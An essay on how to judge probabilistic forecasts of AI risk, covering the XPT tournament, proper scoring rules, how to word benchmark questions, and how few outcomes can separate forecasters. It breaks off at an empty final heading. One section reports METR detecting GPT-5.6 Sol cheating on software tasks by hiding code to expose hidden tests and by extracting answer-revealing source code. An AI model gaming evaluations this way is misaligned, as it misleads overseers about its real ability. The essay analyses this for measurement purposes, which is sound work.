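# Judging probabilistic forecasts of AI risk when few outcomes can be observed

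## What makes a forecast good, and why AI risk forecasts are hard to check

A probabilistic forecast states how likely an event is. People publish such forecasts about AI systems' test results, AI's effects on jobs and economic growth, accidents involving AI, and human extinction caused by it. We usually judge forecasters by comparing their forecasts with what happened. We can do this every day for someone who forecasts tomorrow's rain, but for someone who forecasts AI risk, we may have to wait decades to observe the outcome, and on some questions we never will.

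In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to experts on the risks concerned and to superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions, mostly geopolitical. Rose Hadshar reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a world population below 5,000) by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts' figure is nearly eight times the superforecasters', and nothing short of extinction can resolve the question before 2100.

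The tournament had 169 participants. Bridget Williams, who wrote up its biological questions, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar reverses the two numbers, but her own table lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so Williams must be right. The 3% comes from only 29 AI experts. Participants made their own forecasts and wrote out their reasons, then argued in teams and revised their forecasts, with prizes for good rationales. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's forecasts.

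The experts may have been an unusual group. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited them partly through organisations that work on existential risk. Readers of the full report, commenting on the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, quoted its finding that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Such selection might explain the experts' 3% estimate, but it cannot show that the estimate is too high. Early outcomes have not helped to judge the estimate either, since accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers by September 2025 did not correlate with views on long-run risk, according to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

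### Consistency, quality and value

One group's forecast can be better than another's in several senses. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three: consistency, the match between what forecasters believe and what they state; quality, the match between forecasts and observations; and value, the benefit a decision maker gains by using the forecast.

A forecast can fail Murphy's test of consistency, which requires it to match the forecaster's belief, before any outcome is known. Suppose an AI researcher privately puts the chance of extinction at 10% but tells an interviewer 1% because she does not want to sound like a crank. Her forecast is bad in Murphy's sense even if 1% turns out to be the sounder number. People can also exaggerate. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, predict that those who see catastrophe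 as imminent will favour overstating the risk and will insist that the inflated figures are sincere. Sometimes people hardly have a belief for the number to match. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute announcement focused on a survey of the public in which people gave extinction estimates six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds than when asked for percentages. The discussion left open whether experts' estimates vary in the same way.

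Judging a forecast's quality requires an observed outcome. One came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the XPT, superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. The result counts against both groups, and more heavily against the superforecasters.

A forecast's value depends on what someone would do with it. Hadshar reports that the XPT's participants also said how they would divide an extra $10,000 for avoiding existential risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. Judging by their choices, a donor with $10,000 to give would have gained little from learning which group's median extinction forecast was closer to the truth. That might not hold for someone allocating $50 billion from scratch, because when the superforecasters were asked about that case after the tournament, they put nuclear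 risk ahead of AI.

Consistency, quality and value depend on one another. Murphy shows by example that the level of consistency directly affects both quality and value. The record contains only the forecast as stated, and the decision maker acts only on that, so if the researcher above believes 10% but states 1%, nobody can use her 10% estimate. Murphy calls the relationship between quality and value nonlinear, and adds that value may not even rise steadily with quality unless one considers the several aspects of quality.

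A forecast that is closer to the best estimate can still lead to a worse decision. Suppose a regulator can require a safeguard that costs 1 unit and fully prevents an accident that would cost 50. The safeguard is worth requiring if the probability of the accident exceeds 1/50, or 2%. Suppose also that the best estimate the evidence allows is 3%, and that one forecaster says 1% and another says 7%. The 1% forecast is closer, but a regulator who believes it will not require the safeguard and will face an expected loss of 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 units. A regulator who believes the 7% forecast will require the safeguard and lose only 1 unit. The decision changes only when the forecast crosses 2%, so a small correction from 1.9% to 2.1% would change it, but a much larger one from 0.1% to 1.9% would not.

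The forecast verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, says that deliberately overforecasting a rare event may be justified where a miss has serious consequences, as with fog at airports. Karger and colleagues (2022) think this is dangerous for existential risk. If policymakers ignore any probability below 1%, they argue, the remedy is to educate the policymakers. They would account for the difference in harm between misses and false alarms after the forecasters report and before the policymakers decide. This seems right for any published AI forecast, since it will reach many readers with different thresholds for acting. An exaggeration that leads one reader to take a sensible precaution will lead another to take a wasteful one, and no reader can correct for it without knowing how large it was.

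A forecast can also be high in quality but low in value because it tells people what they already know. CAWCR's example is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. The AI counterpart might be a forecast that no AI system will exterminate humanity this week. *What is a realistic forecast?* (Ben-Bouallègue, 2026), a paper on machine-learned weather models, makes the general point that a forecast with new information is more valuable to someone who already has a forecast than one that is more accurate but carries the same information as the one they have. A first serious estimate of, say, how often AI agents escape their test environments could be more valuable to a regulator than another survey that refines a familiar estimate of when human-level AI will arrive.

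### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives a probability of x% happen about x% of the time. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and it is not enough to make them good. If AI systems overtake the human baseline on 40% of new tests within a year, someone who answers 40% for every new test will be well calibrated, but her forecasts won't show on which tests AI systems are more likely to overtake humans.

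Scoring rules reduce a forecast and its outcome to a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *x*, where *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *x*)²

The forecaster's Brier score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its best value is 0, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. Conventions differ between papers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock double the Brier score, and Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, flip the sign of the log score so that lower is better for both.

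Both rules are proper. In the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give, a rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities that they hold, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes *q* and states *p*, the expected score is

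*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The forecaster can't control the first term on the right. The second is zero only when *p* = *q*. Someone who believes the probability is 3% expects a score of 0.0291 if they report 3% and 0.0340 if they report 10%.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. One such rule pays forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to what happened. Someone who believes an event has a 3% chance and reports a probability of *p* expects a payment proportional to 0.03*p* + 0.97(1 − *p*). This is largest at *p* = 0, so the rule rewards forecasters for rounding small risks down to zero. Bröcker and Smith show the same fault in the equivalent rule for continuous quantities such as temperature. They also stress that propriety depends only on the rule, and that anyone can check it before there are any observations.

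Here are five invented forecasts for one year, scored both ways.

| Forecast | Stated probability | Happened? | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model scores above 90% on a named mathematics test | 80% | yes | 0.0400 | −0.223 |
| A named company releases a new flagship model by July | 90% | yes | 0.0100 | −0.105 |
| A national parliament passes a licensing law for AI developers | 20% | no | 0.0400 | −0.223 |
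| An AI system wins a named programming contest | 10% | yes | 0.8100 | −2.303 |
| An AI failure kills more than 100 people in one incident | 2% | no | 0.0004 | −0.020 |
| **Average** | | | **0.180** | **−0.575** |

Answering 50% to everything would have earned a Brier average of 0.250 and a log average of −0.693. This forecaster did better on both, despite her miss on the programming contest. If she had given the contest 1% instead of 10%, her Brier average would have worsened to 0.214, still better than the 50% answers, but her log average would have dropped to −1.035, far worse than theirs. If she had said 0%, her Brier average would have been 0.218, but her log average would have been minus infinity, and no later forecast could raise it. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means deciding how heavily to penalize a confident miss. In 2022, Karger and colleagues recommended log-based scores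 for existential risk because the Brier score barely distinguishes one small probability from another.

We can learn almost nothing about calibration from five forecasts that each give a different probability. Bröcker and Smith think it is difficult, if not impossible, to usefully evaluate a single probability forecast under any scoring rule. This problem applies to forecasts of human extinction, which could happen only once.

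### Which AI forecasts get an observation

AI forecasts vary a great deal in how many outcomes are available to check them against. Forecasts about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems on which developers publish their models' scores, have the most. Many results come out, often within a year, and anyone can look them up. The XPT had questions on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

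Economic and research milestones take longer to resolve. The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and includes labour force participation in OECD countries and the share of American GDP from software and information services. These quantities can be measured, but a decade provides few independent readings of them, and a forecaster who turns out to be wrong in 2030 will already have had eight years of influence.

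Outcomes provide almost no evidence for judging forecasts of rare harms. XPT participants estimated the chance that AI would cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. For 2030, the median estimate was 0.01% among superforecasters and 0.35% among AI experts. The question will resolve on time, but the answer will almost certainly be "no", which both groups expected.

Forecasts conditional on a policy are hard to check for a different reason. To estimate how much a licensing law would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, a forecaster needs two probabilities, one with the law and one without it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock use the difference to measure the law's effect, but only one of the two situations will occur. Forecasts with other conditions also can't be tested if the condition isn't met. After the tournament, superforecasters gave a median 1% chance of human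 extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. If AGI has not arisen by then, this forecast can't be judged right or wrong.

Unconditional forecasts of extinction are the hardest to check, because no one would be left to record the outcome if extinction happened.

### Why the observations are scarce

Long horizons are the obvious reason AI risk forecasts are hard to check. They also make it harder for forecasters to improve, because forecasters learn from feedback and a question about 2100 will provide none within a working life. Karger and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, suggest that the two camps failed to converge partly because longer horizons reduced the risk of embarrassing feedback, leaving people free to look for evidence that confirmed their views. In support, they note that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts at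 long range but not at short range. The organisers could not reward accuracy on questions beyond 2030, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. A question designer who wants quick answers can ask about next year instead, but next year's events may have little to do with extinction. The 2022 paper calls this the trade-off between rigor and relevance.

When an event is unlikely, even an observed outcome provides little information about which forecast was better. If humanity survives to 2100, the Brier score will be 0.0009 for the experts' 3% forecast and 0.00001 for the superforecasters' 0.38%. After 78 years of waiting, the scores will differ by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Weather forecasters also predict rare events, but they can check many more forecasts. The made-up rain record that CAWCR uses to teach verification covers just one year and contains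 365 pairs of forecasts and observations.

Where precedents exist, they could make up for some of this. XPT teams forecasting natural pandemics could start from history. They most often put the yearly chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of the population within five years at 0.3% to 0.35%, which compounds to between 20% and 24% by 2100. They disagreed about which centuries to count and how far modern medicine lowers the risk. Williams reports that on most questions about the use of bioweapons, counting only cases that met the question's terms gave a base rate of zero, and forecasters split over whether to include attempts and suspected cases. For extinction caused by AI, there are no cases of any kind and no agreed near misses.

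People may agree on every fact and still dispute whether a forecast event took place, because they define it differently. According to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation of society. The same survey's forecast for "transformative AI" by that year, defined as a year in which world GDP exceeds its previous record by more than 15%, was 3.75%. Casual readers treat the two terms as near synonyms, yet the probabilities differ by a factor of more than three. One XPT question avoided the wording problem by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. That question will have a clear answer, but the answer will depend partly on Bostrom himself. People can also dispute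 what caused an event. For pathogens that might have leaked from a laboratory, the organisers planned to have a panel estimate the likelihood of a leak and to count a 30% likelihood as 0.3 of an event. A disaster in which AI played some part would need similar treatment.

Some forecasts change what people do. If a forecaster warns of an avoidable disaster and people act to prevent it, her record shows a false alarm. Karger and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, give an example about biological risk, with effect sizes that they admit are guesswork. Forecasters put the chance of human extinction at 10%, and policies chosen with the help of better forecasting reduce it to 5.7%. If humanity then survives to 2100, nobody can tell whether 10% was an accurate estimate of the risk without those policies. The XPT asked for all-things-considered probabilities, so its forecasts include the effects of any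 response that participants expected. Two participants who agreed about the dangers of the technology could therefore give different answers if only one expected governments to respond.

The last cause applies only to extinction. If it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, which undermines both the record and the scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster believes *q*, states *p*, and knows that she will receive a Brier score only if humanity survives. Her expected penalty is then (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest at *p* = 0 whatever she believes. The log score fails in the same way. If anyone is around in 2100 to look up the XPT's medians, 0.38% will have scored better than 3%, even if 3% was the better estimate.

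## Writing questions whose outcomes can be observed

Even when the outcome of an AI forecast can be observed, the result may depend on how it is measured. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. Suppose a forecaster had given a 20% probability to some AI system scoring at least 90% by the end of that month. Her Brier score would be 0.04 if the judge used the 62.7% score and 0.64 if the judge used the 99.9% score.

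The gap comes from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores also used different reasoning settings, but that hardly matters, since at maximum effort Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. OpenAI had noticed the same sensitivity in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

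Both Astra scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Someone could sensibly forecast either score, as long as the question specifies which one.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, puts this into a formula. Leaving out most of the subscripts, a benchmark score *Y* is

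*Y* = *h*(*θ*; *p*, *r*, *j*) + *ε*

Here *θ* is the model's underlying ability on the date of the test, and *h* is a particular version of the benchmark. The procedure *p* includes the prompt and the harness, *r* is the computing budget, *j* is the judge or scoring method, and *ε* is error. Costa uses the formula only to make the assumptions behind a trend explicit, and does not estimate it from data. Question writers can also use it as a good checklist. If a question leaves open anything on the right-hand side, whoever judges the question will have to choose it later, when everyone can see which choice favours which forecaster.

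### The parts of a question

A question writer starts by naming a quantity, but even a familiar one, such as computing power per dollar, can be vague. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere points out that people count operations at different levels of numerical precision, and that some count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation while others count it as two. The dollar figure is also unclear when a chip maker invests a billion dollars in an AI company that spends the money on that chip maker's chips.

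The time horizon, which many AI forecasts use, has a similar weakness. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon depends on which tasks are used. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's own tasks. The author had expected a factor of about 4. A forecast that AI will reach "a one-week time horizon" therefore has no definite meaning until the forecaster names a set of tasks.

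A question should also specify the measuring instrument and its version. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, and its hardest section, Tier 4, had 50 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a second version released on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7. If each of those 19 faults had prevented correct work from getting credit, a perfect mathematician could have scored at most 62% on the old Tier 4. A forecaster who gave a low probability to any model passing 70% might then have been right because of errors in the benchmark rather than limits in AI capability.

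Testing conditions can also change without a new edition of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that in November 2025 Epoch raised the limit on tokens (the units of text models read and write) tenfold because more and more models were reaching it. Epoch re-ran only a selection of recent, strong models under the new limit. A question that spans such a change should specify a token limit or state that whatever limit the tester regards as standard at the time will apply.

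The writer then has to name the source that will resolve the question. On launch day, OpenAI gave only the 99.9% for Astra in the summary of its announcement. News outlets compared this with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness. TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had made this comparison without mentioning the harness. A question that accepted "credible media reports" would have been open to this error. Epoch's FrontierMath scores have also differed from OpenAI's, and Epoch suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger setup, more computing power or a different subset of problems. It therefore seems wise to state whether a developer's own figures count.

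A question needs to say which event must happen by the deadline, because a company may release a model in one year and a tester may publish its score in the next. Scores may also be corrected after the deadline. On 11 May 2026 Epoch announced, on the page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags were probably valid. The corrected version came a month later. Anyone resolving a FrontierMath question on 31 May would have had only scores that Epoch had just called into doubt. One solution is to resolve the question some months after the deadline, using the latest corrected scores for models that were tested in time.

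Judges can also make mistakes when they resolve questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about current events and resolve them several months later. An expert forecaster rechecked 100 of the rulings and found that two gave the wrong answer and two more should have been annulments. In all, three questions deserved annulment, one because its data source had stopped collecting data during a US government shutdown and two because their sources did not publish the required figures. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, compared with a historical rate of about 8% at Metaculus, a forecasting website where people write the questions.

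Error rates like these might be tolerable for ordinary questions, but they distort the record for rare harms. Suppose serious accidents occur on 2% of a set of questions, and the judge catches them all but also wrongly rules "yes" on 1% of the rest. The record would show accidents on 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3%, of the questions. A forecaster who correctly said 2% every time would appear to underestimate the danger. With obscure events, a judge can just as easily rule "no" when the event did happen. Bosse and colleagues found that their agents tended to treat an empty web search as proof that nothing had happened, which is reasonable for an invasion but not for an entry in a sanctions database. A search could likewise miss an AI incident that a company handles internally. "Will an AI agent escape its test environment this year?" is therefore a poor question unless it names a register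 in which companies must report such escapes.

### When the instrument is withdrawn

The last part of a question covers what happens if the measurement stops. The terms of *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, handle this unusually well. They name the forecaster Eli Lifland as the judge. If METR releases a clear successor to its task suite with comparable difficulty, he will use the successor. He can adjust scores if a model has trained on the test tasks, but he can't use the best of many automatically graded attempts, because human programmers don't get that help. Late results for models released in 2026 count if the delay brought no unfair advantage. One trader explained that if METR published nothing more, the doubling time would be calculated from the record-setting models already measured.

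Other question writers annul a question if its outcome becomes unclear. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* carries a warning that it may become ambiguous and resolve as "N/A". A trader there quoted a rough poll in which METR staff gave, on average, a 29% chance that the longest horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026, assuming METR was still reporting something like its present metric.

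Annulment looks neutral, but it can bias the forecasts. METR is more likely to stop reporting a horizon if models outgrow its tasks, so the questions that disappear would mostly have come out as "yes". Say a forecaster believes that there is a 50% chance of a horizon above 40 hours. She also thinks that METR will publish a usable figure with probability 0.4 if the horizon is that long and 0.9 if it isn't. The chance of a "yes", given that anyone scores her forecast at all, is

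(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

A proper scoring rule will therefore reward her for stating 31% even though she believes 50%. Extinction forecasts have a more severe form of this problem, because no one can score them if the event happens. Where possible, the question should include a fallback, such as a second test or a panel's estimate, so that fast progress doesn't cancel the question.

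### One question under three scores

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much can hang on one missing clause. METR (2026) tested the model on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite of software tasks in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. In another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. Suppose somebody had written this question beforehand:

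*Will METR measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 24 hours or more by 31 July 2026?*

The answer depends on how METR scores the cheating. The last column gives the Brier score of someone who forecast 30%.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | METR's estimate | 95% interval | Answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | no | 0.09 |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | yes | 0.49 |
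| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given | yes | 0.49 |

METR's usual practice is to count cheating as failure, so a judge would probably say "no". But METR published all three figures in the same post and considers none of them a robust measurement. A forecaster who had said 90% could fairly complain that the question never mentioned the usual practice. Another could argue that METR had not "measured" the horizon at all and demand an annulment. A better version would read:

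*This question resolves "yes" if METR publishes on its website, by 23:59 UTC on 31 July 2026, a point estimate of at least 24 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, counting every detected cheating attempt as a failure. A lower estimate under the same rule resolves it "no", even if METR calls the estimate unreliable. If METR corrects the estimate by 31 October, the corrected figure counts. If METR replaces the suite before testing the model, the result on the new suite counts. If METR publishes no estimate by the deadline, a named panel that has made no forecasts on the question will give a probability that the horizon is at least 24 hours, and the judge will use that probability as the outcome.*

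This version resolves "no" at 11.3 hours, and the 30% forecaster scores 0.09. Counting cheating as failure is useful to readers who want to know how much honest work the model will deliver. It may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might have managed it honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

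Careful wording also can't remove the uncertainty in the measurement. The interval for the 11.3-hour estimate is 5 to 40 hours, which includes the 24-hour threshold. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. We would therefore know how the question resolved but still be unsure whether GPT-5.6 Sol could finish a 24-hour task half the time. Anyone who uses the answer to judge a forecaster should also consider the interval.

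### Comparing old and new instruments

A clause that accepts a successor suite works only if the two suites give comparable scores. When Epoch AI released the corrected FrontierMath, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a significant increase in AI's mathematical capabilities, with a new model in the lead. The increase could come from better models or better problems, and the only way to separate the two effects is to run the same models on both versions.

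Costa compared METR's Time Horizon 1.0 with its replacement, 1.1, using seven systems measured on both. He fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two sets of horizons. A slope of 1 would mean the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor, which would leave doubling times unchanged. The fitted slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so horizons grow faster on the new suite. If that slope is right, a doubling time of 4.5 months on the old suite becomes 4.5/1.206, or about 3.7 months, on the new one. Manifold's doubling-time question has answer ranges half a month wide, so the change of suite alone would move the answer down by two ranges.

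The sample has only seven systems, and the interval for the slope only just excludes 1. Removing any single system leaves the slope between 1.126 and 1.275, which suggests that no one model is responsible for the result. Costa also treats the old scores as if they had no error, but ignoring such error normally flattens a fitted line, so it would not by itself explain a slope above 1. He calculates that reliably detecting a departure of 10% would require about 31 systems tested on both suites. METR and others who revise benchmarks could plan for this by choosing in advance a range of weak and strong models to run on both versions.

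The same preprint contains a wider audit of the public record up to 12 August 2026. Of the 62 AI systems Costa collected, only seven had both a published estimate of training compute (the total computation used to train the model) and a METR 50% horizon. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had a compute estimate but no METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a METR horizon but 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed system in the sample released in 2026. In this record, a forecast that a certain amount of compute will bring a certain time horizon can therefore draw on only seven data points, which are close together in time.

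A precisely worded question can still be hard to resolve. Sempere's forecasting group defined a "leading lab" as one that, within the past two years, had carried out a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. A judge needs compute figures to apply this definition, and Sempere warns that they may not be available in future.

Costa also found that of 71 quantitative events, mostly benchmark results, 52 (73%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme. By a standard index of concentration, the record is about as diverse as one with 1.85 equally represented sources. If METR's tasks favour the kind of work that AI systems do well, all 52 results share that bias. A forecaster's success on ten METR questions also partly reflects her understanding of METR.

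These percentages apply only to Costa's sample. The audit is a single-author preprint, and he chose the systems partly because they had the records he needed for an analysis of compute and capability. He says the sample is not a census and lists four known systems that it lacks. Another selection might give a figure quite different from 73%. The selection is less likely to explain the missing compute estimates, since a sample chosen for a compute analysis should, if anything, contain too many systems with estimates.

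### Precise questions and meaningful ones

The easiest way to get a clear answer is to ask a narrow question. Metaculus asks "Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?" and defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. When the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discussed this question in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, more than 1,300 forecasters had produced a combined probability of 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with that forecast but object that the definition is too "watered down" to mean much for policy. They think a model's exam results don't even let us predict whether it will replace workers, let alone whether managing the arrival of human-level AI should be a global priority.

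A question's title should probably describe what will be measured. A policymaker who reads "intelligence parity, 96%" will take it to mean far more than passing exams, and the forecasters may not all have read the terms. "Will AI pass graduate exams in three subjects before 2040?" would have been a duller title but a less misleading one. Forecasts can also vary widely with how the terms are defined. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, a reader considering a contest question about a hit song created by AI put his estimate at anywhere from 5% to 80%, depending on what would count as created by AI.

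The objection is a weaker reason not to ask the question, because an exam result can still distinguish forecasters who expected fast progress from those who didn't, whether or not it predicts anything about jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather see forecasts of labour-market change or military spending on AI, or studies of how people's work changes when they use it, but they concede that such impacts are harder to define and measure. Suppose we ask whether AI will automate 10% of restaurant work by 2035. Sempere observes that businesses often don't automate a job as it stands, and a restaurateur might design a new menu around what machines can cook. The judge would then have to decide whether AI had automated the old work or replaced it with something else.

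Sempere sees two ways to handle an imprecise concept, and likes neither. Forecasters can leave it loose and accept that they are talking about slightly different things, or they can put a great deal of effort into defining it. He reports that a colleague knows of at least five definitions of human-level AI. He also describes a compromise from *Future Indices*, a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in which the question writer combines several overlapping questions, each precise but incomplete, into an index. A failure to measure one of them would then not decide the result. For human-level AI, the questions might cover graduate exams, long software projects, the share of office tasks that firms hand to AI, and wages in occupations exposed to AI.

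How much an index helps depends on whether its parts fail separately. If *k* indicators have errors of equal size *σ* and each pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the error of their average has standard deviation

*σ* √[(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) / *k*]

Averaging four independent indicators halves the error of a single one, but if the indicators have a correlation of 0.7, averaging reduces it by only 12%. Four benchmarks that use the same harness, or four figures from the same testing programme, could easily be that closely correlated. Averaging also does not remove a bias they all share, so an average of four exam scores still measures only exam performance. The index gains most from combining different kinds of evidence, such as a benchmark, a labour statistic and a field experiment.

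Costa accepts that several kinds of measurement are needed but argues against averaging them into a single "AGI score", because they differ in what they measure and how reliably. The writer of an index can partly answer this objection by fixing the weights before anyone forecasts and publishing each component next to the total. Readers who care about jobs can then ignore the exam results. This makes more work for everyone, and Sempere adds that a bundle of very similar questions can be dull to forecast. He also thinks that some concepts, such as "disempowering humanity", stay ambiguous however many indicators we use. If AI systems ran most of a country's economy while elected officials kept the formal power to switch them off, two people could agree on every indicator and still disagree about whether humanity had been disempowered.

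## How much a short record of outcomes can show

Even when everyone agrees on a question's outcome, that outcome may do little to show which of two forecasters is better. An assessor can calculate how much it could show before scoring either forecaster, using only their two forecasts.

The likelihood ratio for two forecasters is the probability one gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave. Someone with prior odds on which forecaster is right should multiply them by this ratio once the outcome is known. The logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two log scores. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that, for a given rate of false alarms, no test has a better chance of telling two rival distributions apart than one based on the likelihood ratio. So if the ratio is close to 1, a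 more sophisticated scoring method won't help show which forecaster is right.

Take two people who give 20% and 0.12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. These were the figures of the concerned and the sceptical camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Suppose both people state them at the start of 2026, 75 years before the deadline, and expect the same risk in every year. With a yearly hazard of *λ*, the chance of getting through *t* years without a catastrophe is e^(−*λt*). For the worried forecaster this must equal 0.80 after 75 years, so *λ* = −ln(0.80)/75, or about 0.3% a year. The sceptic's hazard is −ln(0.9988)/75, or about 0.0016% a year. After ten uneventful years, the likelihood ratio in the sceptic's favour is

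e^(−0.00016) / e^(−0.02975) ≈ 0.9998 / 0.9707 ≈ 1.03

The odds have shifted by 3% in the sceptic's favour. A reader who began by thinking the two forecasters equally likely to be right would now give the sceptic a 50.7% chance. If all 75 years pass without the forecast event, the ratio will be 0.9988/0.80, or about 1.25, and that chance will rise to 55.5%.

A ten-year record will probably show even less than this, because many people who worry about AI expect the danger to grow as the systems improve. If a share *g* of each forecaster's total hazard falls in the first ten years, the ratio becomes (0.9988/0.80)^*g*.

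| When the risk comes | Share in the first ten years | Shift in the odds after ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Half of it in the first ten years | 50% | 11.7% |
| The same every year | 13.3% | 3.0% |
| Yearly risk grows in proportion to time | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Yearly risk grows with the square of time | 0.24% | 0.05% |

The XPT's forecasters put most of the risk after 2030. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity, the median AI expert gave 0.35% by 2030 and 12% by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.01% and 2.13%. If both groups had spread their risk evenly over the years, the absence of such a catastrophe by 2030 would shift the odds between them by about 1.2% in the superforecasters' favour. Under their actual forecasts, it would shift the odds by only 0.3%. Extinction forecasts are even harder to check. According to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts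 on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%. If a critic thinks this is a hundred times too low, humanity's survival to 2030 would shift the odds against the critic by only 0.01%.

### How many questions it takes

With many questions, the same reasoning gives a sample size. Let *m* be the better forecaster's average advantage in score per question, and *s* the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores. If the questions are independent, the better forecaster will be ahead with a probability of about 95% once the number of questions reaches

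*N* ≈ (1.645 *s*/*m*)²

Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability and a rival always states double. Under the log score, the formula gives these numbers:

| True probability | Rival's forecast | Questions needed | Events expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 50 | 10 |
| 2% | 4% | 670 | 13 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 6,900 | 14 |

The number of questions needed grows about tenfold each time the event becomes ten times rarer, but the number of events needed hardly changes. Detecting a forecaster who doubles every probability takes about a dozen events. This is feasible for benchmark records, but few regulators would want to wait for a dozen deadly AI accidents. The standard is also modest, since the better forecaster only has to be ahead, perhaps only slightly.

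### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

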